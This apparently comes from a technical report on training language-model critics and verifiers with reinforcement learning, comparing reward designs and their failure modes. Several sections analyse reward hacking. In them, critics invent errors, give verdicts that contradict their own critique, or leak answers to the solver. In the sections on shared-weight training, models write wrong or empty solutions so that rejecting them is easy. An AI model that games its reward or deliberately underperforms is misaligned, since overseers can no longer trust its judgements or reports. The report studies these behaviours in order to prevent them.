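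They used the four levels in the earlier table as the reward for a critic with 35 billion parameters. The critic also sees a reference solution when one is available. The next table shows how its scores on 94 held-out proofs changed as they improved the training. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other two.

| Version of the critic | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Combined score |
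|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.1 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Rewarded for the verdict only | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.4 |
| Rewarded for matching the expert's findings | 66.1 | 72.1 | 69.0 |
| With more annotated proofs | 56.8 | 79.8 | 66.4 |
| With repaired proofs as valid examples | 81.4 | 77.0 | 79.1 |
| Accepting only if all eight passes accept | 79.4 | 85.0 | 82.1 |

Rewarding the findings rather than the verdict raised the combined score by 2.6 points. The gain came almost entirely from invalid proofs, where the score rose by 4.8 points, or fewer than five proofs. This suggests that learning to find the right error also helps a critic notice that a proof has one. But the table only covers verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the critic now reports fewer errors that aren't there.

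The mix of training proofs mattered more than the reward. Most of the additional annotated proofs were flawed, because the team had picked difficult cases, and the critic began to reject almost half of the valid proofs. The team then had models repair flawed proofs as the experts had suggested, and added about 1,200 repaired proofs that passed a check by strong models. Acceptance of valid proofs rose by nearly 25 points.

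The reward scale can also encourage critics to invent errors. On an invalid proof, a critique that blames the wrong step still earns 0.5, while a complete critique can earn 1, so GRPO will favour the complete critique when both appear in a group. But if none of the critiques finds the real error, those that reject the proof for invented reasons still score higher than those that accept it.

*Judging the Justification* (2026) describes a related method that doesn't need expert critiques. It samples several judgments of the same case and rates whether each one's reasons are sound, cover what matters, and support the decision. Training then makes the better judgment in a pair more likely than the worse one. Even when every judgment reaches the right verdict, the method forms pairs from differences in the reasons. In the shirt example, it could pair critique A with critique C, although both earn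 the same outcome reward.

### Requiring every pass to accept

The last row of the table above uses a rule that Kong and colleagues call pessimistic verification. The critic reads each proof eight times, and the proof fails if any reading ends in a rejection. This helps with subtle flaws. If the critic has a 30 percent chance of noticing a flaw on each reading and the readings are independent, it has a 94 percent chance of noticing the flaw at least once in eight readings.

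By the same arithmetic, more passes make a valid proof more likely to be rejected. Let f be the chance that one pass reports a nonexistent error in a valid proof and rejects it. The probability that every one of n independent passes accepts the proof is (1 − f)ⁿ. The table gives this probability in percent. The last column is for 64 passes, the number Shao and colleagues used when they searched for proofs of the hardest contest problems.

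| Chance of an invented error per pass | Accepted by 1 pass | Accepted by all 8 | Accepted by all 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 92 | 53 |
| 5 | 95 | 66 | 4 |
| 10 | 90 | 43 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 80 | 17 | less than 0.1 |

A critic that invents an error in one out of twenty readings looks reliable when it reads each proof once. But under the eight-pass rule, which accepts a proof only if all eight readings find no error, it rejects a third of valid proofs. Under a 64-pass rule, it rejects nearly all of them.

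The rule did much less harm to Kong and colleagues' critic. Its acceptance of valid proofs fell only from 81.4 to 79.4 percent, whereas eight independent passes would have lowered it to about 19 percent. The critic must therefore reject mostly the same valid proofs on every pass. It must also tend to miss the same invalid ones, because eight independent passes would have caught practically all of them, but the critic still accepted 15 percent. The rule's benefit outweighs its harm for this critic, but a critic whose false errors vary from one pass to the next would do far worse.

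Shao and colleagues combined repeated reading with meta-verification to label new proofs automatically. The critic writes several analyses of a proof. If an analysis reports a problem, the meta-verifier reviews it several times, and the analysis counts only if most of the reviews confirm it. If enough confirmed analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis contains a confirmed problem, the proof gets a score of 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

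The second check removes much of the added risk of invented errors that comes with repeated reading. If an invented error has a 20 percent chance of passing one review, it has about a 6 percent chance of passing at least three of five independent reviews. Reviews by one model are unlikely to be independent, so the protection is probably weaker. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues report that spot checks agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure. By then the meta-verifier influenced the labels as well as the reward, so an invented error that it consistently accepts could become the basis for a low score in the labels.

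### Penalising invented errors by rule

An earlier method tried to penalise invented errors without a second model. Bao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing Distribution Shifts of LLM Self-Critique via On-Policy Self-Play Training*, had one model write a solution, criticise it and then correct it. A rule lowers the critique's reward if the critique finds fault with a solution that has the right answer or finds no fault with one that has the wrong answer.

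Both cases depend only on the outcome label, so the rule penalises the same mistakes as an ordinary outcome reward. It does not penalise critique C, because the shirt solution is wrong. Bao and colleagues call such cases ambiguous and use a refinement reward for them, which depends on how often the model's corrections succeed after it reads the critique.

Three settings of the rule were tested on Qwen2.5-7B. The model's corrected answers were right 76.1 percent of the time with a penalty of 1 for a bad critique, 77.5 percent with a bonus of 1 for a good critique and no penalty, and 78.5 percent with both. No setting left the rule out, and the tests measured final answers, so it's unclear how many invented errors the rule prevented.

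### Errors that a program can check

Another approach makes the critic state its objection in a form that needs no judgement to check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim together with a witness, which is evidence that lets someone else test the claim. The witness may be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction within the answer. The critique counts only if a checker with a limited budget upholds it. "Step 1 is wrong" has no witness, but "25 percent of 40 is 8" does, in a sense, because anyone can do the sum, get 10 and dismiss the objection.

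For images, a critic's evidence of an error can be the error's location. In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained critics to decide whether a picture matches its description and, when it doesn't, to point out the problem. In one version, the critic wrote an explanation, and a small language model judged whether it meant the same as a reference explanation. In the other, the critic drew a box around the faulty region. The reward for the box was its overlap with a reference box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover.

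The two versions were almost equally accurate. Starting from an earlier critic that scored 0.650 on a test of such judgements, training with boxes led to 0.661 and training with explanations to 0.662. For a second model that started at 0.654, the results were 0.671 and 0.670. Each training step took about a fifth less time with boxes, and a critic can't raise the overlap by writing more persuasively. But Zhang, Liu and colleagues compare these scores only with the models' scores before this training, not with an equally long run on verdicts alone, so the gain of one or two points may have little to do with the boxes. A box also shows where an error is but not what it is, so a critic could mark the right cup and still be wrong about what the error is.

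Zhang, Liu and colleagues also tested how to combine the two rewards. If they are multiplied, as DeepSeek did, a well-placed box gets no reward when the verdict is wrong. The researchers show that this weakens the training signal for location. If the verdict is right with probability p, the signal-to-noise ratio of the location part of the update is at most p times what it would be with separate rewards. They therefore copied the faulty images into a second task that rewarded only the box. The two models' overall scores rose a little further, to 0.668 and 0.680, with clear gains on counting and pointing, but both models got worse on mazes.

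Keeping the product of the two rewards makes more sense for a critic of proofs. With separate rewards, the critic could describe a real error in one task and give an unrelated verdict in the other without losing any reward. The product at least rewards the critic for doing both together.

### When the outcome reward repaired the damage

An experiment from October 2026 seems to show the opposite, because imitation caused the invented errors and an outcome reward removed most of them. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) dropped one condition from each of a set of undergraduate theorems to produce 4,707 false statements. For each statement, they had a program that tests a proposed counterexample by checking whether the remaining conditions hold and the conclusion fails.

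In one experiment, Qwen3-4B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of false statements with their counterexamples, then asked whether 347 true theorems were true or false. Before fine-tuning, the model called only 2.6 percent of them false, although on 62 percent it ran out of space before reaching a verdict. After fine-tuning, it called 70 percent of them false. Given a theorem about when a sequence of continuous functions has a continuous limit, it offered the functions xⁿ on the interval from 0 to 1 as a counterexample. These are a well-known example of a sequence with a discontinuous limit, but they don't satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The model had learned to produce answers that resemble counterexamples, but not to check whether they were valid.

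The next stage was reinforcement learning with GRPO, again only on false statements. With a sparse reward, which gave 1 if the conclusion failed on the proposed object, the model recognised 84 percent of the true theorems, compared with 36 percent at the start and 21 percent after fine-tuning. The average over four runs was 75 percent. With a second reward, which added partial credit for each condition the object satisfied and a penalty for giving up, the average was 71 percent. The difference between the two rewards was larger when the prompt had the same form as in training, at 66 against 33 percent.

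Zouak and colleagues attribute this gap to how each reward treats giving up. Under the sparse reward, a failed counterexample and an admission that there is none both earn 0, so the model loses nothing by giving up. Under the partial-credit reward, a failed counterexample in the right format earns between 0.10 and 0.35, while giving up loses 0.20, so the model learns to propose a counterexample almost every time. The drawback of the sparse reward is that the model gave up on 10 percent of the false statements in the test, compared with 2 percent under partial credit.

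This outcome reward differs from the usual one for critics, which checks only the verdict. Every statement in training was false, so the usual reward would have taught the model to answer "false" every time. The program instead tested the object that the model put forward. The result supports checking the content of an objection, and it is a reason to be wary of partial credit for bad ones, such as the 0.5 that Kong and colleagues give for blaming the wrong step. Their critic also trains on valid proofs, where any false accusation earns 0, which should offset some of the effect.

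Requiring a critic to give evidence that can be checked doesn't prevent false accusations if the reward for accusing is too high. Bottman and Oblomkov trained bug-finding models that had to supply a failing input, and the models still rejected about half of the correct programs when the reward for a successful accusation was large enough.

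## Verdicts that do not follow from the critique

A critic can find a real error and still give a verdict that contradicts it. Suppose it writes about the shirt solution, "Step 2 is wrong, because 10 percent of 30 is 3 dollars", and ends with "correct". Critique D does the reverse, approving all three steps and ending with "incorrect". Both are detached verdicts, because the text supports one verdict and the critic gives the other. An invented error is a different fault, since the claim "25 percent of 40 is 8" is false but would be a good reason to reject the solution if it were true.

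Checking whether a critic's claims are true won't reveal whether its verdict follows from them. *Judging the Justification*, which studies judges that pick the better of two responses, scores how sound a judge's reasons are separately from how well they support the verdict. To test the scores, the researchers edited 2,000 judgments and counted how often each score fell by more than 0.05.

| Edit | Soundness fell (percent) | Decision support fell (percent) |
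|---|---|---|
| Reverse the verdict and keep the text | 1.0 | 95.5 |
| Replace the evidence with invented details and keep the verdict | 90.5 | 19.5 |

The decision-support score is a verdict's margin when everything the text leaves open counts against that verdict, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For coding questions, correctness has a weight of 0.40, following instructions 0.25, completeness 0.20 and clarity 0.15. Suppose the text establishes that response A is better on the first two and doesn't compare the responses on the others. Even if B is better on both completeness and clarity, A leads by 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, so the verdict "A" follows from the text and scores 0.65. The verdict "B" has a worst-case margin of −1, because A could be better on all four, so it scores 0.

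A high score for decision support doesn't mean the reasons are true. One judgment got full marks even though it called "about 5 minutes" factually correct for a trip that takes light more than six hours.

### Why the outcome reward permits it

The outcome reward does not depend on the critique's text, so critique D earns the full reward on a wrong solution. On a right solution, a critic can report an error that isn't there and still earn the full reward by answering "correct".

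The critic writes its text before its verdict, but training encourages it to base the verdict on the text only while the written check is more reliable than its other information. Suppose the check gives the right verdict 65 percent of the time, a guess from the problem's difficulty is right 80 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The two disagree on 41 percent of solutions, and the guess is right in 68 percent of those cases, so a critic that overrides its own text gets more reward than one that follows it. It would get the same reward by writing text to fit the guess, which removes the contradiction but produces invented errors and unsupported approval.

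### How often text and verdict disagree

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly measured the disagreement between critiques and verdicts. Two models, Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-OSS-20B, judged whether answers to medical and scientific questions met a list of criteria. A larger model then decided whether each critique supported its verdict.

In seven of eight settings, the critique supported the verdict more often when the judge gave the verdict first. Judging all the criteria in one call made the smaller judge much less consistent. Neither judge had received the critic training this report describes.

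Putting the verdict first may make the critique more consistent with it, because the judge can then write reasons to fit, but the verdict can't have been based on that critique. This order didn't make the verdicts worse. Verdict-first judges were the most accurate in five of the eight settings, and Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that when a weak judge writes its critique first, mistakes in the critique can lead it to a wrong verdict.

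Other studies use a broader measure, the share of right verdicts that come with bad reasons, including reasons that invent errors or miss real ones. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this spurious correctness and counts a reason as bad if it doesn't match a reference judgment. It found that agreement between a judge's reasons and the reference helps predict how well models trained with that judge perform, beyond what the judge's accuracy predicts.

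*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) compares how models judge responses with how they solve math problems. On MATH-500, models very rarely combined a right answer with an invalid solution, or a wrong answer with a valid one. When the models picked the better of two responses, they often made the right choice but gave a flawed critique. This supports the argument that a right verdict is much weaker evidence of sound work than a right answer. However, the comparison assesses critiques only by their similarity to human ones.

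*Judging the Justification* found non sequiturs in 21.5 percent of the reasons it examined, which is the closest figure to a rate of verdicts that do not follow from the critique. Its training method reduced this to 3.3 percent. These judges compared open-ended answers, so the figure is only a rough guide to critics of mathematics.

### Rewarding the critic for the revision

With a refinement reward, the critique's text affects the reward because a solver reads it and revises its solution, and the critic's reward depends on whether the revised solution is right. Critique A includes a specific change for the solver to make, which is to set the tax to 3 dollars, while critique D includes none.

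*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CTRL, a method for training a critic of computer programs. The only reward was whether the solver's revised program passed unit tests. The critic and the solver both started as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and only the critic was trained.

The critic was trained in two stages. In the first, the model saw each program's test results and used them to write a critique, and the critic was then fine-tuned on these critiques with the test results removed from the prompt. In the second, the critic wrote several critiques of each program, the solver revised the program once for each critique, and GRPO reinforced the critiques whose revisions passed. PPO had been unstable because its estimates of a critique's value were too noisy.

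The table gives results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, as percentages of all programs.

| Critic | Right after revision | Wrong programs repaired | Right programs spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88 | 0 | 0 |
| Untrained model | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| After fine-tuning | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| After reinforcement learning | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| The same, after three rounds of revision | 15.15 | 8.12 | 0.85 |

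The fine-tuned critic repaired more programs than the untrained model, but it led the solver to break 38 percent of the programs that were already correct. Reinforcement learning cut this to 11 percent. The verdicts' F1 score, averaged over passing and failing programs, rose from 61.2 to 68.6 with fine-tuning, then only to 69.1 with reinforcement learning. The refinement reward therefore improved the advice much more than the verdicts.

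Spoiled solutions matter more when the solver revises repeatedly. If each round corrects a share r of the wrong solutions and spoils a share s of the right ones, the share of right solutions moves toward r ÷ (r + s). Xie and colleagues simulated weak critiques with r = 0.15 and s = 0.3, and strong ones with r = 0.3 and s = 0.1. With these values, the share of right solutions approaches 33 percent for the weak critiques and 75 percent for the strong ones.

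### What happened to the verdicts

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that refinement rewards on their own made critics worse at recognising either right or wrong solutions. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K with three versions of the reward:

- 1 if the revised solution is right, and 0 otherwise
- the same, minus 1 if the original solution was already right
- 1 for turning a wrong solution into a right one, 0.2 for keeping a right one right, and 0 if the revision is wrong

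With the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative. The solver made fewer correct solutions wrong, but it didn't fix many more wrong ones, because the critic tended to encourage it to keep its answer. The two rewards should behave alike, because for any given solution they differ by a constant, which doesn't change the expected update.

The third reward made the critic too aggressive. The solver corrected more wrong solutions, but the critic did not effectively reduce the number of correct solutions that the solver changed to wrong ones. With each of the three rewards, the verdicts became more accurate on one class of solutions and less accurate on the other.

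The rewards encourage different advice. Suppose that urging a change repairs 40 percent of wrong solutions and spoils 30 percent of right ones, while advising no change leaves every solution as it was. Under the first reward, urging a change earns more on average than advising none when the critic puts the chance that the solution is right below 57 percent. Under the third, that threshold rises to 87 percent, because keeping a right solution earns so little. If the solver gets most of its problems right, the first reward will usually favour leaving the solution alone.

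Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. The first uses only an outcome reward for the verdict, and it raised accuracy on both right and wrong solutions. The second rewards the critic for

R = (1 if the revised solution is right) + β₁ × (1 if the verdict is right),

where β₁ sets the weight of the verdict. A further penalty keeps the critic close to the model from the first stage, so that it doesn't lose what it learned there. For Qwen2.5-7B, they report gains of 9.02 percent on the kinds of task used in training and 5.70 percent on others.

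### Accurate verdicts and useless advice

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) started from the opposite problem, a critic that gave good verdicts but poor advice. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on critiques from a larger reasoning model, keeping only those with the right verdict. This raised the accuracy of its verdicts on AIME 2025 from 51.8 to 80.6 percent. But when the solver used these critiques to revise its solutions, its accuracy rose only from 14.4 to 15.0 percent. The critiques often reached the right verdict through flawed or superficial reasoning. They usually identified where the error was but gave only vague advice on how to fix it.

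The remedy adds two rewards together. The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict. If it rejects a wrong solution, the solver writes several revisions, and the critic also earns λ times the share that are correct. With λ = 1, the critic earns 1.75 if six of eight revisions are correct. Tang and colleagues trained first with λ = 0, which is an ordinary outcome reward and saves the compute needed for revisions, and then with λ = 1. The table shows the solver's accuracy after one revision. In each half of the table, the solver and the critic started as the same model.

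| Critic | Qwen2.5-14B, AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 14.4 | 13.7 | 45.8 | 49.1 | 67.6 | 77.7 |
| After fine-tuning | 15.0 | 15.2 | 46.6 | 51.3 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| After λ = 0 | 18.5 | 19.1 | 51.4 | 55.1 | 73.5 | 80.4 |
| After λ = 0, then λ = 1 | 21.2 | 23.0 | 55.7 | 56.3 | 72.8 | 80.3 |

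The outcome reward alone improved the solver's results in every column, so it doesn't leave the critique useless. Part of that gain may come from the verdicts, since a correct verdict of "incorrect" prompts the solver to try again. For Qwen, the refinement reward added another 2.7 to 4.3 points. For the R1 model, which is much better at solving the problems, it added 1.2 points on one test and slightly lowered the scores on the other two. The last row also includes more training than the row above it, so even Qwen's gain may come partly from the extra training.

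### A cheaper version with one revision

In their work on second-order rollout, Yang and colleagues treat the revision as a way to reduce noise in the outcome reward. If k of n revisions are right, they add

- 0.1 × k/n when the verdict is "correct"
- 0.7 × k/n when the verdict is "incorrect"

to the usual 0.7 for a right verdict. More revisions would give a more precise estimate, but they used n = 1 to limit the cost. On MATH-500, the extra term improved Qwen2.5-7B both as a critic and as a solver. This was true whether the model trained only on critiques or on solving as well, although the paper shows these gains in a chart and doesn't state their size in the text.

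The next table compares the four rewards when every revised solution is right.

| Original solution and verdict | CTRL | Critique-RL, second stage | RefCritic, λ = 1 | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 1 | 1 + β₁ | 1 | 0.8 |
| Right, rejected | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, rejected | 1 | 1 + β₁ | 2 | 1.4 |
| Wrong, accepted | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

In CTRL, a critic can describe the real error, call the solution correct and still earn the full reward if the solver repairs it. RefCritic gives that critique no reward. The formula from Yang and colleagues has a different weakness. It gives the critic 0.7 for rejecting a right solution, as long as the solver keeps its answer. Suppose that after a rejection, the solver keeps a right answer 90 percent of the time and repairs a wrong one 30 percent of the time. Rejecting then earns more reward on average unless the critic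 is more than 84 percent sure that the solution is right. The critic still became more accurate in their experiments, so this incentive didn't outweigh the benefit of the training there.

### Handing over the answer

Refinement rewards introduce a different shortcut. A critic can solve the problem itself and put its answer in the critique, so the solver only has to copy it. Suppose a solver revises the shirt solution many times with each critique from the earlier table.

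| What the solver receives | Revisions that reach 33 dollars (percent) | Gain over no critique (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 60 | 0 |
| A: the tax should be 3 dollars, not 4 | 90 | +30 |
| B: "I get 33" | 95 | +35 |
| C: 25 percent of 40 is 8 | 40 | −20 |
| D: every step is right, but the verdict is "incorrect" | 65 | +5 |

The refinement reward distinguishes critique A from critiques C and D, which the outcome reward could not do. But it ranks critique B above A, even though B doesn't identify any error.

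Xie and colleagues tell the critic in its prompt not to provide direct solutions. Tang and colleagues use rules to filter out of their fine-tuning data any critiques that may leak the solution. Both measures act on what the critic sees before or during training, and neither reward penalizes leaking. A strict penalty would also be hard to define, because it would rule out good critiques such as Critique A, which gives the correct tax and leaves the solver only to add 30 and 3.

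Some evidence suggests that the CTRL critic does more than hand over its own solutions. It also raised the CodeContests success rate of GPT-4o, a stronger model than the one it was trained with, by up to 23.5 percent (relative). A critic that only handed over its own programs would help a stronger model less, though it might still solve some problems that GPT-4o fails.

One can also restrict what the critic passes to the solver. In a revision experiment by Zhang, Li and colleagues, the judge had access to the marking criteria but could only choose one to three hints from a fixed list of eight, such as "check factual claims". A separate call, without the criteria, turned the hints into written feedback. One revision raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. This method keeps the criteria from the solver, but in mathematics the second call could still solve the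 problem and include the answer in its feedback.

### Solvers that don't need the critique

The solver in the example reaches the right answer 60 percent of the time without a critique, so a critic can receive a refinement reward even when its critique contributes nothing. Subtracting this 60 percent baseline is useful for measuring a critic, but it does not change GRPO training, because all critiques of one solution share the same baseline and GRPO already subtracts the group's mean reward.

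A capable solver makes good and bad critiques harder to tell apart during training. With one revision each, critique A beats critique D in 32 percent of comparisons, loses in 6 percent, and ties in 62 percent. With eight revisions each, A has the higher success rate 83 percent of the time. If a better solver reached the right answer 98 percent of the time with A and 95 percent with D, single revisions would tie in 93 percent of comparisons. This may be why the refinement reward added so little for the R1 model in RefCritic.

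Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, measured this effect on writing tasks. They had Qwen3-8B revise the same first drafts using different kinds of feedback. The first drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100.

| Feedback | Gain in score |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| A generic critique | +1.01 |
| A critique of a different text | +0.55 |
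| The trained critic's critique of this text | +2.78 |

About a third of the gain came without any critique. The remaining 1.8 points depend on the critique's content, since a critique that the same critic wrote about a different text did worse than no critique.

### Scoring the text itself

Another way to make the reward depend on the critique's text is to compare that text with a human expert's. In their work on judges whose reasons differed from those of experts, Wang and colleagues multiplied the outcome reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the expert's. The score is average precision, which is higher when the matching reasons come early in the list. If the expert gave two reasons and the judge lists four, including both of the expert's, the score is 1 when the two matches come first and 0.42 when they come last. A right verdict gets no reward if none of the judge's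 reasons match the expert's.

This requires a human critique for every training example. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had human critiques for only 12,000 of their 60,000 pairs of responses. They used these to train one model to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover, and a second to label each point as matched, missing or misstated in the judge's critique. With m matched, u missing and e misstated points, the score is

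q = 2m ÷ (2m + u + 2e).

A critique that matches two points, misses one and misstates one scores 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. The judge's reward is 0 for a wrong verdict and 1 + λq for a right one, where λ is the weight of the text. When every sampled verdict on a pair is wrong, all the rewards are 0 and GRPO gets no training signal. The judge then tries again, and this time it is shown the key points and their labels but not told which response is better.

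Li and colleagues measured how often a correct verdict came with an unreliable critique, defined as one that agreed with at most half of the human's core argument. For a judge based on Gemma3-12B, the rate was 17.1 percent with the full method and 25.8 percent without the reward for key points. The full method averaged 70.3 percent accuracy on seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4 percent for ordinary GRPO with an outcome reward. The judge needs the two helper models only during training.

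A model trained with the judge's verdicts as its reward also improved. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 84.8 to 87.1, whereas training with the outcome-rewarded judge lowered it to 83.7.

EnGRICH still gives a reward of 1 to a correct verdict whose critique matches none of the human's points, so a verdict that doesn't follow from its critique loses only the bonus for matching. Wang and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by the matching score, which removes the whole reward in that case. But multiplying also gives nothing to a correct verdict supported only by a good reason that the human didn't mention.

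*Judging the Justification* avoids this by checking the judge's reasons against the responses. A Llama judge trained only on outcomes judged 46.7 percent of response pairs correctly in both orders on RM-Bench, and 39.1 percent on JudgeBench. Adding comparisons between judgments that reached the same correct verdict to its training raised these shares to 52.9 and 42.6 percent. DeepSeek's meta-verification also covers, in principle, verdicts that do not follow from the critique.

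### Comparing the three kinds of reward

Kim and colleagues compared a reward for the text, a reward for the revision and a combination of both. They trained three copies of a Qwen3-8B critic with GRPO, and in each case a larger model, gpt-oss-120B, supplied the reward:

- The critique-quality reward rated the critique alone, without looking at the revision.
- The outcome-gain reward compared the revision with the first draft, without looking at the critique.
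- The combined reward, TAIScore, rated the whole exchange. The judge considered whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the solver followed it, and whether that part of the text improved.

They also used each critic to produce revisions, and then trained the solver to prefer the improved texts to its own first drafts.

| Critic | Gain from one revision | Solver's own score after training |
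|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, without critic training | +1.49 | 75.41 |
| Critique-quality reward | +1.90 | 75.18 |
| Outcome-gain reward | +2.11 | 75.63 |
| TAIScore | +2.78 | 75.96 |

The combined reward did best on both measures, but its lead over the outcome-gain reward shrank from 0.67 to 0.33 points after the solver trained on the revisions. The lead may have shrunk because the training used only revisions that improved on the first draft, which would exclude the results of many bad critiques.

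TAIScore also depends on how a model rates the exchange, so a critic could learn to write what that model rates highly. Claude Opus 4.8 rescored 800 of the exchanges and picked the same best critique for 89.5 percent of the prompts, which suggests the scores don't just reflect one model's preferences. These critics gave writing advice without judging anything right or wrong, so the comparison doesn't show which reward best prevents verdicts that don't follow from the critique.

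Which critique works best also depends on the solver that has to use it. In a separate test, Kim and colleagues found that larger critics wrote critiques that looked better on their own but hardly improved the revisions, while larger solvers improved more when given the same critiques. They then trained a critic for each of three solvers and used each critic to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B raised its score by 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the critic trained for Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained for Llama-3.2-3B.

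## When the critic is trained on solutions from the same model

A critic matches its solver most closely when a single model does both jobs. This saves the memory and computing time that a second model would need. It also requires little extra data collection, because training a solver already produces many solutions that a program has labelled. These solutions stay up to date as the solver improves and its mistakes change. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) warns that a critic trained on poor solutions from a fixed solver may overfit or learn to exploit its reward.

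The trained model can also use its own verdicts to decide when to revise. In *PAG* (2025), a model revises an answer only if it has judged that answer wrong. An earlier method, SCoRe, always required a second attempt, which tended to become a near copy of the first.

When the critic and solver share weights, every update to the critic also changes the solver, and therefore the solutions the critic has to judge. The reward can then rise because the solutions have become easier to judge, even if the critic has not become better at judging. Heimdall's updates could not change the solutions it was trained on, because another model had written them.

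### Wrong solutions written on purpose

In the clearest case, from their work on second-order rollout, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only on critiques. One version criticised solutions it had just written, and it did much worse than a version trained on a fixed set of solutions. Competition problems are much easier to get wrong than to solve, and according to Yang and colleagues, the model seemed to have found a shortcut: it deliberately wrote wrong solutions and then labelled everything incorrect.

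The word "deliberately" is an interpretation. Training rewarded only the critique tokens, so it never directly reinforced wrong solutions for being easy to reject. The damage must have reached the solver through the shared weights. For example, updates that made the model more likely to write about mistakes may also have made it more likely to make them. Once most solutions were wrong, the label imbalance would have favoured rejecting everything. The same behaviour could therefore arise without the model planning it.

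Yang and colleagues found two ways to avoid this. One was to keep the solutions fixed by sampling ten for each problem before training and building a balanced set from them. The other was to train on solving and critiquing together, with a reward of 1 for a correct solution and 0.7 for a correct verdict.

The table compares the average rewards that two strategies earn for one solution and one critique under each arrangement. The honest model solves 45 percent of the problems, as Qwen2.5-7B did late in joint training, and is assumed to give the right verdict 75 percent of the time.

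| Training | Tries to solve and check | Writes wrong solutions and rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh solutions, reward for verdicts only | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Fixed solutions, half of them correct, reward for verdicts only | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Fresh solutions, reward for solutions and verdicts | 0.98 | 0.70 |

If the critic is trained on a fixed set of solutions, the model gains nothing by becoming a worse solver, because the critic never judges its new solutions. Rewarding correct solutions also removes the incentive, because the model loses more reward for a wrong solution than it gains from the easy verdict.

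But the second remedy depends on the solver's accuracy. At 75 percent accuracy on verdicts, honest work earns more than sabotage only if the model solves more than 17.5 percent of the problems. Early in joint training, Qwen2.5-7B solved about 10 percent, so honest work would have earned 0.63 and sabotage 0.70. Two other features of the joint training probably discouraged sabotage. The solver's tokens received the solver's reward directly, so a wrong solution earned 0 however easy it was to reject. The filter described earlier also dropped every problem whose solutions were all wrong, so a model that failed on purpose would have had no solutions left to criticise.

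Fixed solutions worked better only when the model trained on critiques alone. When it trained on solving and critiquing together, fresh solutions gave better results on both tasks.

### Fresh solutions without sabotage

Training a model only to critique fresh solutions can also make it better at solving problems. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, after training three Qwen2.5 models this way for 1,000 steps. The 7B model averaged 38.4 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, close to the 38.9 percent of a copy trained only to solve problems, and its solutions were about a quarter as long. The 1.5B model scored 21.7 percent, compared with 20.2 percent for the copy trained to solve.

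The accuracy of the critics' verdicts on solutions written by a different model also rose, from 45.6 to 62.3 percent for the 1.5B model and from 64.5 to 69.5 percent for the 7B model.

The likely reason is how Chen and colleagues selected the solutions. They discarded malformed and overlong outputs and any output without a single final answer. They also dropped problems that the model had failed on every attempt, and filled each batch with equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions. Under these rules, a model that rejects everything is right half the time, and making its solutions worse doesn't raise that share. The shortcut that Yang and colleagues describe raises the reward only if wrong solutions can outnumber correct ones in the critic's data. The two teams also started from different versions of Qwen, so the selection rules may not explain the whole difference.

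Chen and colleagues also compared ways of combining training on solving with training on critiquing. Mixing the two in every step gave the 7B model an average of 37.2 percent, below the 38.9 percent for solving alone. Alternating between phases of each gave 40.3 percent. Mixing in each step did help in the second-order rollout experiments, but the drop in Chen and colleagues' results shows that rewarding both tasks doesn't guarantee that they support each other.

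### Empty solutions and middling scores

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways joint training can fail. The model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, writes programs and compares them in pairs, giving each a score from 1 to 10. Training rescales the score to a value v between 0 and 1, and tests determine whether the program is correct (y = 1) or incorrect (y = 0).

One failure is called the "Empty Solution Loop". If the critic trains on pairs of incorrect programs, the solver may begin to produce empty or trivially wrong programs, which the critic can easily score near zero for a high reward. This can happen even though correct programs are also rewarded, because when every program for a problem fails, the solver's advantages are all zero and don't push it toward a correct one. The critic still gets its reward, and its updates change the weights it shares with the solver.

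Their remedy is to train the critic only on pairs with at least one correct program. This removes the problems on which the solver gets no signal, as the filters in the other two studies do. The model still has some incentive to make judging easy. It could write one correct program and leave the others blank, and only the solver's reward discourages this.

The rule also skews the labels toward acceptance, since at least half of the programs given to the critic are correct. If the solver succeeds 80 percent of the time and the pairs are random, about 83 percent of the programs in the remaining pairs are correct.

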